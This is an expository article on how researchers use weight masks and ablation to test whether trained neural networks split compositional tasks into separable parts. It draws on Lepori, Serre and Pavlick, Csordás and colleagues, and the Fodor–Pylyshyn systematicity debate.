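# Subnetwork Masking and Ablation as Tests of Structural Compositionality in Trained Networks

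## The question: does a network split a task into parts?

Researchers use subnetwork masking and ablation to find out how a trained neural network performs a task with several parts. They take a network that already does the whole task, search its connections for a small set that can do one part alone, and then delete that set to see whether the network can still do the rest. If it can, the network has divided the work between separable pieces. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) called this property structural compositionality in *Break It Down*, and defined it as the extent to which a network breaks a compositional task into simpler operations and carries out each in its own module.

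The main illustration is a visual puzzle. The network receives four images, each containing two shapes. In three of them, one shape lies inside the other and touches it. The network has to pick out the fourth, which breaks this pattern. In that image, the smaller shape might be inside the larger one without touching its outline, touch it from outside, or lie outside it without touching it.

A rule like this, which holds only when two simpler rules both hold, is called a compositional rule, and the simpler rules are called subroutines. We can write the compositional rule C as C = SR₁ & SR₂, where the subroutines SR₁ and SR₂ are Inside and Contact in this example.

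A network that solves the puzzle might contain something like an Inside detector and something like a Contact detector, and combine their outputs. Alternatively, it might store templates of whole rule-following images and compare each new image with them. It would then have learned the conjunction "inside and in contact" without having either half of it available separately. Both kinds of network could answer every training puzzle correctly, so telling them apart requires examining their internal workings.

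### Weights, masks and ablation

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. Each connection multiplies the signal it carries by a number called its weight. In modern networks the units form layers. An image, for example, enters the first layer as pixel values, each later layer computes from the output of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the answer.

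A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the network can do the task. What it has learned is stored in the weights, so if it has separate detectors for Inside and Contact, the separation should be visible somewhere among them. But a large network has millions of weights, and none is labeled with its function.

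Researchers therefore test the weights by removing some and watching what changes. They first freeze the trained network, keeping its weights fixed, and call the frozen network the base model. They want to find out what the network learned from training on the full task, and training the weights further would make that harder to see.

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight in a network. Multiplying each weight by its mask entry keeps the weight if the entry is one and sets it to zero if the entry is zero, so that the connection carries no signal. For example, applying the mask (1, 0, 1) to a toy network with weights 0.8, −1.3 and 0.4 gives 0.8, 0 and 0.4. The part of the base model that remains under a mask is a subnetwork. Swapping the zeros and ones gives the mask (0, 1, 0), which leaves 0, −1.3 and 0. This is the ablated model, which is the base model with the subnetwork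 removed. Lepori and colleagues write the weights of the subnetwork for subroutine *i* as θ ⊙ mᵢ, where θ is the frozen weights, mᵢ is the mask, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication.

The mask, a pattern of zeros and ones, is learned in a second round of training while the weights stay fixed. The search favours small masks because removing a subnetwork that took up most of the base model would leave too little for the ablated model to do anything, whether or not the network had separate parts.

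### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose the search has produced a mask for Inside. Lepori and colleagues test it on two kinds of puzzle, each with three images that follow the full rule and one that doesn't. In an Inside case, the odd image shows two shapes that touch with neither inside the other, so it differs from the rest only in Inside. In a Contact case, the odd image shows one shape inside the other without touching it, so it differs only in Contact. A pure Inside detector would solve the Inside cases, but on Contact cases it would give the same output for all four images, so it would have to guess and would be right a quarter of the time.

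The subnetwork test checks whether the subnetwork performs its own subroutine and fails at the other one. The ablation test checks whether removing the subnetwork impairs performance on its own subroutine but not on the other. For a mask trained on Inside, the two hypotheses predict the following:

| | The network detects Inside and Contact separately | The network matches whole templates |
|---|---|---|
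| Subnetwork for Inside | High accuracy on Inside cases, low on Contact cases | About the same accuracy on both |
| Ablated model (that subnetwork removed) | Low accuracy on Inside cases, high on Contact cases | About the same loss on both |
| Inside accuracy minus Contact accuracy | Positive for the subnetwork, negative for the ablated model | Near zero for both models |

The template column follows from how a template works. A template uses a single stored comparison to reject both images that fail on Inside and images that fail on Contact, so removing the weights used for that comparison damages both subroutines.

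Both tests are needed to support the claim that a network splits a task into parts. If a subnetwork passes the subnetwork test, some of the frozen weights are enough to compute Inside without also computing Contact. But the full network might also compute Inside elsewhere, or use the same weights to help compute Contact when the rest of the network is present. The ablation test helps check these possibilities by measuring what the remaining weights can do without the subnetwork.

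The predictions describe ideal cases, but the definition of structural compositionality allows for degrees. A network could keep most of the Inside computation separate from Contact and share a little of it. Lepori and colleagues found separable subnetworks in many of their models, though few split the task perfectly. A difference near zero is harder to interpret than a large one, because the search may have missed a separate subnetwork.

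### The older dispute

The idea that networks match templates goes back in large part to Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Connectionism was then a newly popular research programme that modelled the mind with networks of simple units. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking is computation over structured symbols, a "language of thought".

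Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the difference with two toy machines that both infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape and, whenever "P and Q" appears, writes P. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" whose activity excites a node labelled "A". The Classical machine's complex expression contains the simple one as a part, whereas the network's two nodes are related only causally. The label "A and B" has parts, but the node doesn't, and swapping the labels would not change how the network runs. A node spread over a hundred units has a hundred physical parts, but these are constituents in their sense only if the parts themselves stand for something.

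Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity explains why this should matter. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a huge phrase book might know only one of these sentences, because one can learn any entry without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that speakers don't know their language as a list of memorised sentences. The two sentences have the same parts, and each part makes about the same contribution to both, so someone who understands one also understands the other. They argued that thought is like this too, and that even animals without language are unlikely to be able to learn "the square is larger than the triangle" but not the reverse.

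A connectionist can build a network that handles both sentences, but can just as easily build one that handles only one of them, or one that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Nothing in the architecture rules out such gaps, whereas on the Classical view one would expect none. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of psychology, though they allowed that a network might *implement* a Classical machine, as neurons presumably do.

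Connectionists disputed the premise. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument assumes connectionism does without structured representations, and that the many attempts to build them into networks show this assumption is wrong. One well-known attempt, Paul Smolensky's tensor products, encodes a word such as "John" and a role such as "agent" as separate lists of numbers, multiplies each number in one list by each number in the other, and adds up the products for all the words in the sentence. In principle, a network can then handle a familiar noun in a position where that noun never appeared in training. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), who defend an updated language of thought, object in *The Best Game in Town* that the original elements lose their identity in the product, so the scheme only simulates compositionality.

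Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was difficult partly because connectionists had to explain systematicity without merely implementing a Classical architecture. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found that a good number of models had been offered as answers, but judged it generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

Neither side's argument settles whether a particular trained network splits a task into parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about what an architecture guarantees, so it doesn't rule out a network acquiring separate parts during training, and such a network wouldn't refute it. The question also matters in practice because, as Lepori and colleagues note, the apparent lack of compositionality in networks became a key reason for building explicit symbolic machinery into AI systems, and networks without such machinery have since succeeded at increasingly complex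 tasks. These networks may be using better templates, or they may have learned separate parts during training.

### What counts as a part

Philosophers usually define compositionality in terms of symbols and meanings. In *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, Fodor and Lepore describe it as the idea that the meanings of complex expressions are built from the meanings of their constituents. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues explain what makes a constituent discrete. In the phrase "pink square object", one can delete "square" without changing the rest. In a picture of a pink square, the same region represents both the pink and the square, so neither can be erased without the other. They also look for role-filler independence, which means, for example, that "John" stays the same constituent whether he loves or is loved.

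Lepori and colleagues draw on this literature but define compositionality in terms of functions. They call a system compositional if it implements "a set of discrete constituent functions that exhibit some degree of ...". It represents *blue circle* compositionally if it can represent *blue* without *circle* and *circle* without *blue*. The ablation test applies the deletion criterion fairly directly by removing Inside and checking whether Contact still works.

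Fodor and Pylyshyn's constituents, however, are parts of a representation, whereas a subnetwork is part of the machinery that produces representations. A network with an Inside detector, a Contact detector, and an output unit that becomes active when both detectors do would easily pass both tests. Yet its output unit is causally connected to the detectors and contains neither of them, an arrangement that Fodor and Pylyshyn refused to count as constituent structure. The puzzle also doesn't test role-filler independence, because its rule doesn't depend on which shape is inside which. A positive result is therefore evidence against template matching, but much weaker evidence that the network has a language of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classical dispute was about whether thoughts have meaningful constituents at all, not exactly about compositionality.

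In her 2022 talk *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, Pavlick came closer to the original notion by turning it into requirements on a network's internal representations. Two of these are that changing one constituent should not affect the others, and that the representation of a part should play a causal role in the representation of the whole. She studied networks that name simple drawings by their shape, layout and stroke. After removing the information about layout from a network's representation of a drawing, she checked whether a classifier could still read off the shape and stroke. Her networks met the first requirement, but the evidence for the second was more tentative. Her method is also a form of ablation, but it edits a network's representations, whereas masking edits its weights.

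The standard itself is open to challenge. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that discrete constituents and role-filler independence fit human cognition poorly. If he is right, partly entangled subroutines do not by themselves make a network unlike a person. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues grant that the mind may contain architectures like deep neural networks alongside symbolic ones.

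### Structure and behaviour

Most earlier research on compositionality in networks studied behaviour. A typical experiment trains a network on blue squares and red circles, then tests it on a blue circle. Correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalization, and according to Lepori and colleagues, such experiments have mostly found that networks lack it. Structural compositionality concerns how a network computes its answers, including its answers to the kinds of puzzles it saw in training. In principle, a network can have either property without the other.

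Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, make a related distinction in somewhat different terms. They use "compositionality" only for architectures or datasets designed so that their components can combine, and "systematicity" for a network's success in exploiting the structure of its data. They point out that an engineer can guarantee a compositional design but not that each module will specialize in a useful part of the task. Lepori and colleagues instead start with ordinary networks, which have no designated modules for Inside or Contact, and look for specialized parts that training may have produced on its own.

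## How a mask over frozen weights is learned

A useful mask has to meet two demands at once: the masked network should perform its subroutine well, and it should keep few weights. Lepori and colleagues combine the demands into one number, which the search tries to make as small as possible:

L(θ ⊙ m) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_d)

The loss L measures how far the masked network's answers are from the right ones on the subroutine's own task. Each of the mask's d entries is one or zero, so the sum counts the weights that the mask keeps, and λ is the penalty for each weight kept.

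To find the Inside subnetwork, Lepori and colleagues compute the loss L on puzzles in which three images show one shape inside the other and the fourth doesn't, regardless of whether the shapes touch. A subnetwork that still responded to Contact would sometimes pick an image based on whether the shapes touch, so removing the Contact weights lowers the loss. The penalty λ is meant to remove weights that make no difference to Inside.

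The mask's entries have to be exactly zero or one. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained masks of this kind before Lepori and colleagues did, and they point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that fractional entries could rescale each weight freely and so change the function the network computes. Multiplying one weight by 0.3 and its neighbour by 0.9 would amount to retraining the frozen network.

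This requirement makes the search hard. One network that Lepori and colleagues studied has 19,398,656 weights in its last stage alone, so the number of possible masks for that stage has about 5.8 million digits. Testing the weights one at a time doesn't work either, since the effect of deleting one weight depends on which others have already been deleted.

Ordinary training relies on slopes, which measure how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, but a mask entry that can only be zero or one can't change by a tiny amount. If each weight had a score and the mask kept weights with scores above zero, a tiny change in a score would usually change nothing, so the slope would be zero, and at the threshold the mask entry would jump. The two main solutions both give every weight a score but replace the jump with something that has a usable slope.

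### Random masks: the Gumbel-sigmoid

Csordás and colleagues make the mask random during training. Each weight has a score l, called a logit, and is kept with probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), where σ is the sigmoid function. Every logit starts at about 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9, so at first the mask keeps most of the weights.

At each training step the program draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂, for every weight, and computes a soft sample:

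z = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

The logarithm term is noise that is as likely to be positive as negative, and the temperature τ controls how close the samples lie to 0 or 1. The program then sets b to 1 if z is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, and multiplies the weight by b.

If a weight has a logit of 2.2, the temperature is 1, and both random draws are 0.5, the noise is zero and z is 0.9, so the network keeps the weight at this step. If the draws are instead 0.01 and 0.9, the noise is about 3.8 and z is about 0.17, so the network drops the weight. Over many steps, the network keeps the weight 90% of the time. Csordás and colleagues prove that this proportion equals σ(l) at any temperature, and they set τ to 1.

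Rounding brings back the jump, and the straight-through estimator gets around it. The program uses the rounded value b to compute the network's answer, but the slope of z to adjust the logit. The formula is b = [1(z > 0.5) − z] + z, where 1(z > 0.5) is the rounded value and the program treats the bracket as a constant when it computes slopes. The two z terms cancel in the value but not in the slope. In the example where the weight drops out, training can still adjust the logit according to whether a little more of that weight would have helped.

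The gradient is only approximate, because the network never ran with the weight at 17 per cent strength. Csordás and colleagues argue that these errors don't build up, because every path from the loss back to a logit passes through at most one such approximation. To make the gradient less noisy, they typically draw four to eight masks for each batch of examples and apply them to different parts of the batch.

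The penalty is a constant α times the sum of the logits. It pushes every logit down equally, so a weight stays in the mask only if the task loss pushes its logit up. After training, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. Most probabilities are close to 0 or 1 by then, so this rounding changes little.

Mask training is random, so it might produce a different mask each time. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained 100 pairs of masks on small image classifiers, with both masks in a pair trained for the same task on the same network. They compared each pair by intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights that both masks keep divided by the number that at least one of them keeps. The average IoU was 93 per cent. A lower IoU wouldn't necessarily mean the search had failed, because a network may have several ways of doing a task and separate runs can find different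 ones.

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) uses a closely related method, the hard-concrete distribution. It stretches the soft sample to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many samples are therefore exactly 0 or 1 without rounding. The penalty is the average probability that a mask entry isn't zero.

### Gradual masks: continuous sparsification

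Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, remove the randomness. They argue that random masks can produce very different outputs for the same input from one step to the next, and that the fixed mask used at the end may behave differently from the random masks used in training.

In continuous sparsification, the mask entry for a weight with score s is σ(βs), where β is the same for every weight and increases during training. At β = 1 the sigmoid curve slopes gently, so its gradients are easy to follow. As β grows, the curve steepens around zero until it is almost a step, with negative scores giving 0 and positive scores giving 1. The search therefore starts on a smooth problem and gradually approaches the problem of choosing a binary mask.

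Savarese and colleagues increase β exponentially, so that after t of T training steps it equals its final value raised to the power t/T. Lepori and colleagues use a final value of 200 and train for 90 epochs (passes through the data), so β is about 14 halfway through. The table shows the mask entry for three scores, each held fixed to isolate the effect of β, although in practice the scores change too.

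| Score s | Entry at β = 1 | Entry at β = 14 | Entry at β = 200 | Final mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1 |
| −0.05 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.00005 | 0 |

The middle row shows a weakness. At the end of training, the program replaces the sigmoid with a true step, so a weight that was at 55 per cent strength returns to full strength. One such weight is harmless, but many would make the final subnetwork noticeably different from the one scored during training.

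Two things limit the rounding error. First, the slope of a mask entry m with respect to its score is βm(1 − m). At β = 200 this is about 50 for a score of 0.001 but only 0.009 for a score of 0.05, so training can still easily move undecided entries but barely changes settled ones. Second, Lepori and colleagues accept a mask setting only if the subnetwork reaches 90 per cent accuracy on its own subroutine. Raising β much further would reduce the rounding error, but Savarese and colleagues warn that a higher final β also makes the slopes vanish earlier, after which training no longer changes the mask.

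The penalty is λ times the sum of the mask entries, and Lepori and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁸. In one ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, their subnetwork for Contact kept 8,059,720 of the 19,398,656 masked weights. That adds 0.08 to the loss, and keeping all of them would have added 0.19. A network that guesses evenly among four images has a loss of about 1.39. Abandoning the task to shrink the mask would therefore raise the total loss, but once the task loss is near zero, the penalty can still be enough to remove weights that contribute almost nothing.

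Lepori and colleagues chose continuous sparsification because it had done better than random masks at pruning, the removal of weights to shrink a network. On a small image network, Savarese and colleagues could remove 94.4 per cent of the weights while staying within 2 per cent of the original accuracy, against 13.6 per cent for an earlier method that used hard-concrete masks. However, Savarese and colleagues trained the weights and the mask together, so the remaining weights could adapt to the removal of others. Frozen weights can't adapt, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about which method finds better subnetworks in a frozen model.

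*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) is a Python toolkit that implements hard-concrete masks and continuous sparsification over weights or neurons. It also includes a baseline that removes the smallest weights.

### Settings that change what the search finds

In continuous sparsification, if neither the task loss nor the penalty moves a weight's score, the starting score determines whether the mask keeps the weight. The weight is kept if its score started at 0.05 and removed if it started at −0.05. Savarese and colleagues varied the starting score from −0.3 to 0.3 and found that the share of weights kept rose steadily with it, whereas λ had little effect. They only tried values of λ between 0 and 10⁻⁸, though, so λ may have had little effect only because it was so small.

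The starting score affects the ablation test. If it is high, the Inside mask may include weights that have nothing to do with Inside, and deleting them could damage Contact. If it is low, the mask may leave out weights that Inside uses a little, and these would stay in the ablated model and help it keep solving Inside cases.

For every model and subroutine, Lepori and colleagues tried all 24 combinations of four starting scores, two learning rates (the size of the training steps) and three places in the network to start masking. Among the combinations whose subnetwork reached 90 per cent accuracy, they picked the one whose ablated model showed the largest accuracy gap between the two subroutines in the expected direction. This search took about 2,448 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 300 for the main experiments.

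Selecting settings this way is defensible if the question is whether a network contains *any* separable subnetwork for Inside, since a poor setting could miss one that exists. But it also selects for the result the experiment is meant to test, so the gap is likely to be inflated. Lepori and colleagues selected the settings on validation puzzles and then trained three new masks with them. This guards against one lucky run, but they still chose the settings by looking at the ablation gap.

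Csordás and colleagues choose the penalty strength α by performance on the full task, not by how modular the result is. They train a mask on that task and raise α until performance starts to drop, then lower it until the masked network recovers, for example to more than 95 per cent of the original performance. If α is too low, the masks for two subtasks contain unnecessary weights, and the subtasks seem to share more weights than they do. If it is too high, the masks lose weights that the subtasks need. The same value worked well across networks of different sizes.

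ResNet50 processes an image in four stages. Lepori and colleagues tried masking the whole network, only the third and fourth stages, or only the fourth. For the ResNet50 models trained from scratch, the search selected one of the two later starting points in 16 of 18 cases. The earlier stages then remain intact in both the subnetwork and the ablated model. A positive result in these cases means that the network separates its subroutines in its later layers, but it does not show how much early image processing they share. Such sharing is compatible with structural compositionality, because two subroutines can use the same basic visual features.

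A mask can have one entry per weight or one per neuron, where a zero removes all of that neuron's weights. Csordás and colleagues mask weights because they regard neurons as "wires" that carry information, while the weights do the computing. Two operations can use the same neurons but different weights, and a mask over neurons would not separate them. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) masks neurons instead. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, alternate between attention blocks, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's representation separately. Circuit probing searches for neurons within one block, and replaces the task loss with one that groups the neurons' outputs by the value of an intermediate variable.

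A neuron mask has far fewer entries than a weight mask, so it has less freedom to fit the task, but it can't separate two functions that run through the same neurons. Two functions may therefore use separate weights even when a neuron mask shows no separation.

Most units also add a constant, called a bias, to the signals they receive. Lepori and colleagues mask only the weights, not the biases, and don't give a reason. This probably matters little for the ablation test, because a unit whose incoming weights are all zero outputs the same value for every image. Its bias alone can't help to tell Inside from not-Inside, although it can shift how strongly later units respond.

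Lepori and colleagues explain why they replaced BatchNorm, a standard component of ResNets that rescales signals using their average and spread. BatchNorm computes these from each batch of images during training and normally uses stored values afterwards. The values stored while the base model was training don't fit a subnetwork, because deleting weights changes the signals. Computing new values from each batch doesn't solve the problem, since they vary between the sets of puzzles used for testing. Their replacement, InstanceNorm, computes the average and spread separately for each image.

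They also trained the base models without dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training. Dropout makes a network more robust to losing parts of itself, which would make the ablation test harder to interpret. Their ResNets therefore differ somewhat from those engineers usually train, and the results may not carry over to networks trained with dropout, which may contain several copies of the same function.

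### How much a mask can learn by itself

When a method trains something new to study a network, its results may reflect what the new part learned instead of what the network learned. This problem first became prominent with probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a network's internal signals to predict, for example, whether a word is a noun. If the classifier succeeds, the network may represent parts of speech, or the classifier may have learned them itself.

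Cao and colleagues proposed subnetwork probing, which uses a mask as the probe. Unlike a classifier, which can add computations of its own, a mask can only delete. They quantified this difference by counting the bits, or yes/no choices, needed to write each probe down. A mask entry takes one bit. A classifier parameter is a real number, and they considered sizes from 1 bit, which is unrealistically low, to 32 bits.

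Cao and colleagues tested both probes on BERT, a transformer language model, with three tasks: labelling parts of speech, identifying grammatical dependencies between words, and recognising names. Their neuron mask has 55,296 entries across BERT's 72 main weight matrices, while the classifier has about 1.2 million parameters. On grammatical dependencies, the mask scored 86.9 per cent and the classifier 76.7. They then shrank both probes. With one bit per matrix, 72 bits in total, the mask still did well on parts of speech and dependencies, while the classifier's accuracy had already fallen sharply at around 20,000 bits. Because 72 bits can't encode the grammar of English, most of the ability must have come from BERT.

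The argument that masks have little room to learn is much stronger for neuron masks than for the weight masks used to test structural compositionality. A mask over BERT's individual weights has about 42 million entries, so storing it takes more bits than storing the full classifier, even at 32 bits per parameter. Lepori and colleagues' masks for ResNet50 have between 19 and 28 million entries. Most of these entries end up as zeros, and the penalty discourages keeping weights, but the training data can still influence each entry.

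Cao and colleagues also trained a new output layer along with each mask, and that layer could have learned part of the task. The odd-one-out puzzles need no new output layer, because the base model turns each image into a list of numbers and the image whose list is least similar to the others counts as the answer.

Bits also measure only how much a mask can store, but its abilities come from the weights it selects. A large network contains so many possible subnetworks that some may perform a task by accident. When Cao and colleagues reset the weights of BERT's main layers to random values, the mask labelled parts of speech about as well as the classifier, at 87.5 against 86.5 per cent. A subnetwork that performs Inside could likewise combine weights that the base model never uses for Inside, which is one reason to also test the model with those weights removed.

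### Masking weights and connections together

A mask can also cover the connections between whole components. In a transformer, each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention block) and each MLP can read the output of every component before it. Each of these connections is an edge, and an edge mask keeps some edges and removes the others. Unlike a weight mask, which shows the weights a function needs, an edge mask shows which components have to pass information to which.

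Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, trained weight masks and edge masks on two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. They used DiscoGP, a method designed for text models that relies on Gumbel-sigmoid sampling. Its loss has three parts, which favor a subnetwork that reproduces the right answers, a remaining network that does no better than guessing, and small masks of both kinds.

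The second part, which Wei and colleagues call completeness, adds an ablation test to the training objective. This addresses a weakness of the basic objective, which rewards finding one set of weights that performs the task even if a second set elsewhere in the network can also perform it. But if training has already pushed the rest of the network towards guessing, that part's failure at the task is no longer independent evidence that the network used the subnetwork for it. The failure also doesn't show whether other abilities survive, which the ablation test for Inside and Contact measures.

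Edge masks need a lot of memory. By Wei and colleagues' formula, a transformer with 12 blocks of 12 heads has 32,491 edges, and doubling both numbers multiplies the edges by roughly 16. There are far fewer edges than weights, but HuBERT with its edges masked didn't fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. Wei and colleagues saved memory by leaving some edges out of the search, with mixed results. On recognising vowels with HuBERT, a moderate cut lowered accuracy from 89.2 to 84.5 per cent, and the most drastic cut lowered it to 42.2.

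The subnetworks were tiny and often did better than the networks that contained them. On the same vowel task, the frozen HuBERT with a trained output layer reached 79.8 per cent accuracy, while a subnetwork with 7.6 per cent of the weights and 3.3 per cent of the edges reached 89.2 per cent. The gain was larger with Wav2Vec 2.0, from 55.3 to 85.6 per cent. Wei and colleagues suggest that deleting weights may help by removing noise, but they acknowledge that training millions of mask scores also lets the network adapt to some extent, much as fine-tuning (further training of the weights) does. Masks on randomly initialised networks usually did clearly worse, so pretraining had contributed something the masks could use. Still, when a subnetwork beats the full model by 30 points, its accuracy is a poor measure of how well the full model performed the task before the search.

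## Separate weights for different operations, shared weights for repeated ones

With one mask for each of two operations, researchers can check how much of a network the operations share. The expected overlap depends on the operations. Inside and Contact are different relations, so a network that splits the puzzle into parts should compute them with different weights. But working out (3 + 4) × (5 + 6) takes two additions, and a network could use the same weights for both.

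Csordás and colleagues define specialization as using different weights for very different functions, and reuse as using the same weights whenever a function is repeated. A network can have each property to a greater or lesser degree.

A solution built from parts should use separate weights for different operations and the same weights each time an operation repeats. If addition and multiplication run through the same weights, neither is a separate part, and further training on one can damage the other, which is known as catastrophic interference. If a network has two adders, it has to learn addition twice, each time from only some of the examples.

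Reuse can also help a network with unfamiliar inputs. Suppose it is trained to compute a × b and (c + d) × e, where every letter is a number from 0 to 10. If one multiplier serves both expressions, its training includes first factors up to 20, the largest value of c + d, so it should also manage a × b when a is 15. A separate multiplier for a × b would never have been trained on a first factor above 10.

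The two properties are not the same as compositionality. Csordás and colleagues point out that a network can combine parts correctly while keeping a separate copy of a part for each place it is used. A network can also use the same weights in two tasks without combining anything.

### Measuring how much two masks share

The IoU of two masks A and B is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. It is 0 if the masks share no weights and 1 if they are identical. A difference in size lowers it, even if one mask contains the other. If one mask keeps 100 weights and another keeps the same 100 and 280 more, the IoU is 100/380, or 0.26. Csordás and colleagues therefore also use intersection over minimum (IoMin), |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|), which is 1 in this example.

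Masks also overlap by chance. If two masks each keep a random fraction p of the weights, they share about p² of all the weights and together cover about 2p − p², so their IoU is about p/(2 − p). That is 0.005 for masks that keep 1 per cent of the weights and 0.33 for masks that keep half. An IoU of 0.2 is therefore far above chance for small masks and below chance for large ones.

Nobody knows how many weights two operations should share, so Csordás and colleagues mostly avoid drawing conclusions from overlap alone. They rely more on the ablation test, in which they invert the mask for one operation.

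### Addition and multiplication in one network

To test for specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Ten input units encode each digit, with one unit on, and two more units indicate the operation. Twenty output units give the answer. Because both operations use the same inputs and outputs, the set-up favours sharing weights, and any separation between the weights for each operation has to come from training.

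Csordás and colleagues used a feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that applies the same weights at every step and carries a memory from each step to the next. Once the networks were almost perfect, where guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time, they froze the weights and trained one mask on addition problems and another on multiplication problems.

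| Weights that remain | Feedforward: addition | Feedforward: multiplication | LSTM: addition | LSTM: multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those for addition | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| All except those for addition | 13% | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| Only those for multiplication | 1% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| All except those for multiplication | 20% | 17% | 1% | 2% |

Every mask passes the subnetwork test. The feedforward network's addition weights usually add the numbers even when given a multiplication problem. The LSTM's addition weights usually output neither the sum nor the product, which suggested to Csordás and colleagues that the LSTM's two operations are more intertwined.

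The ablation test suggests much less modularity. Of the four removals, only removing the feedforward network's addition weights leaves multiplication mostly working. This is partly because the multiplication mask keeps 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so removing it is more likely to take out weights that addition needs. The size difference also means that the IoU could not exceed about 0.26 even if multiplication used all of addition's weights, so a low IoU is weak evidence of specialization here.

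The masks overlap more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. If both operations read the digits through the same input weights, removing those weights ruins both, even if the hidden layers use separate weights to add and multiply. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that inverting a mask can confirm separation only when it is complete. They conclude that the networks have some bias towards specialization, but perhaps too little to prevent catastrophic interference.

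The amount of sharing also depends on the network's size. A network with hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 units can already do the task, but the proportion of shared weights kept changing as Csordás and colleagues tested much larger networks. They also found that networks too small to learn a task well tend to share more of their weights.

### The same addition learned twice

In the test for reuse, a network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and must output a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits. Each pair has its own input and output units. The two sums are the same operation on numbers from the same range, so a single adder would be enough.

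A feedforward network can't run one adder on two pairs at once, so Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair at a time and set the inputs for the other pair to zero. They tested the LSTM in one setting where it received both pairs at every step and could compute either sum at any step. In a second setting, called "forced", it received the first pair for three steps and then the second pair for three steps. Since an LSTM applies the same weights at every step, it could in principle have used one adder on each pair in turn.

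After training a mask for each sum, Csordás and colleagues removed each set of weights and tested what remained:

| Network | Without the weights for a + b: a + b | Without the weights for a + b: c + d | Without the weights for c + d: a + b | Without the weights for c + d: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | 2% | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | 4% | 96% | 99% | 3% |

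The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. The LSTM's results would be close to ideal in a test for separate subroutines, such as Inside and Contact, but here they mean that the network failed to reuse the same weights for the same operation. The ablation test shows that two abilities are separable, but not whether they are different abilities.

To check whether the method can detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues edited a trained feedforward network by hand, copying the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other. The hidden layers then processed both pairs identically, and the masks overlapped almost perfectly in those layers.

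The feedforward network's 20 per cent accuracy after removal is well above chance, so some ability to add the first pair survived. In a follow-up experiment, Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers only, and the networks still got around 90 per cent of both sums right. The researchers suggest that the hidden layers contain several subnetworks that can each add, though they say the cause remains unclear. If so, a network can keep an ability after losing the subnetwork that a mask found for it.

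### Shuffled digits and image classes

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a network reuses weights when it learns tasks one after another. They used permuted MNIST, in which each task rearranges the pixels of every handwritten digit image in its own fixed way. A network that already recognises digits needs only a new first layer to undo the rearrangement and could keep all its later layers.

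They trained the weights and a mask together on each of 11 tasks. After each task they froze the weights in its mask and reset the others to random values. They always made the whole first layer available for retraining, so each new task could in principle share all the later weights. While the network had enough unused weights, it shared less than 20 per cent. Sharing increased only when the free weights ran out, starting with the small output layer.

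When Csordás and colleagues started each new mask with an 88 per cent chance of keeping an old weight and a 27 per cent chance of keeping a new one, the later layers shared much more. The network could therefore reuse its weights, but ordinary training didn't lead it to do so. This remedy requires knowing in advance which tasks should share weights, which we usually don't know.

The last experiment by Csordás and colleagues used networks that classify photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Researchers usually expect such networks to rely heavily on features that many classes share, such as edges and textures. Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more masks, each on the data with one class left out. They kept the output layer fixed so that a mask couldn't disable a class just by cutting off its output unit.

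Accuracy on the class whose weights were removed fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a simple network and by almost 100 per cent in ResNet-110, a much deeper one. Accuracy on the other classes fell only a little. Without the airplane weights, the simple network often labelled airplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three tend to appear against blue backgrounds. The cat and dog classes interfered with each other, so removing the weights specific to one improved accuracy on the other.

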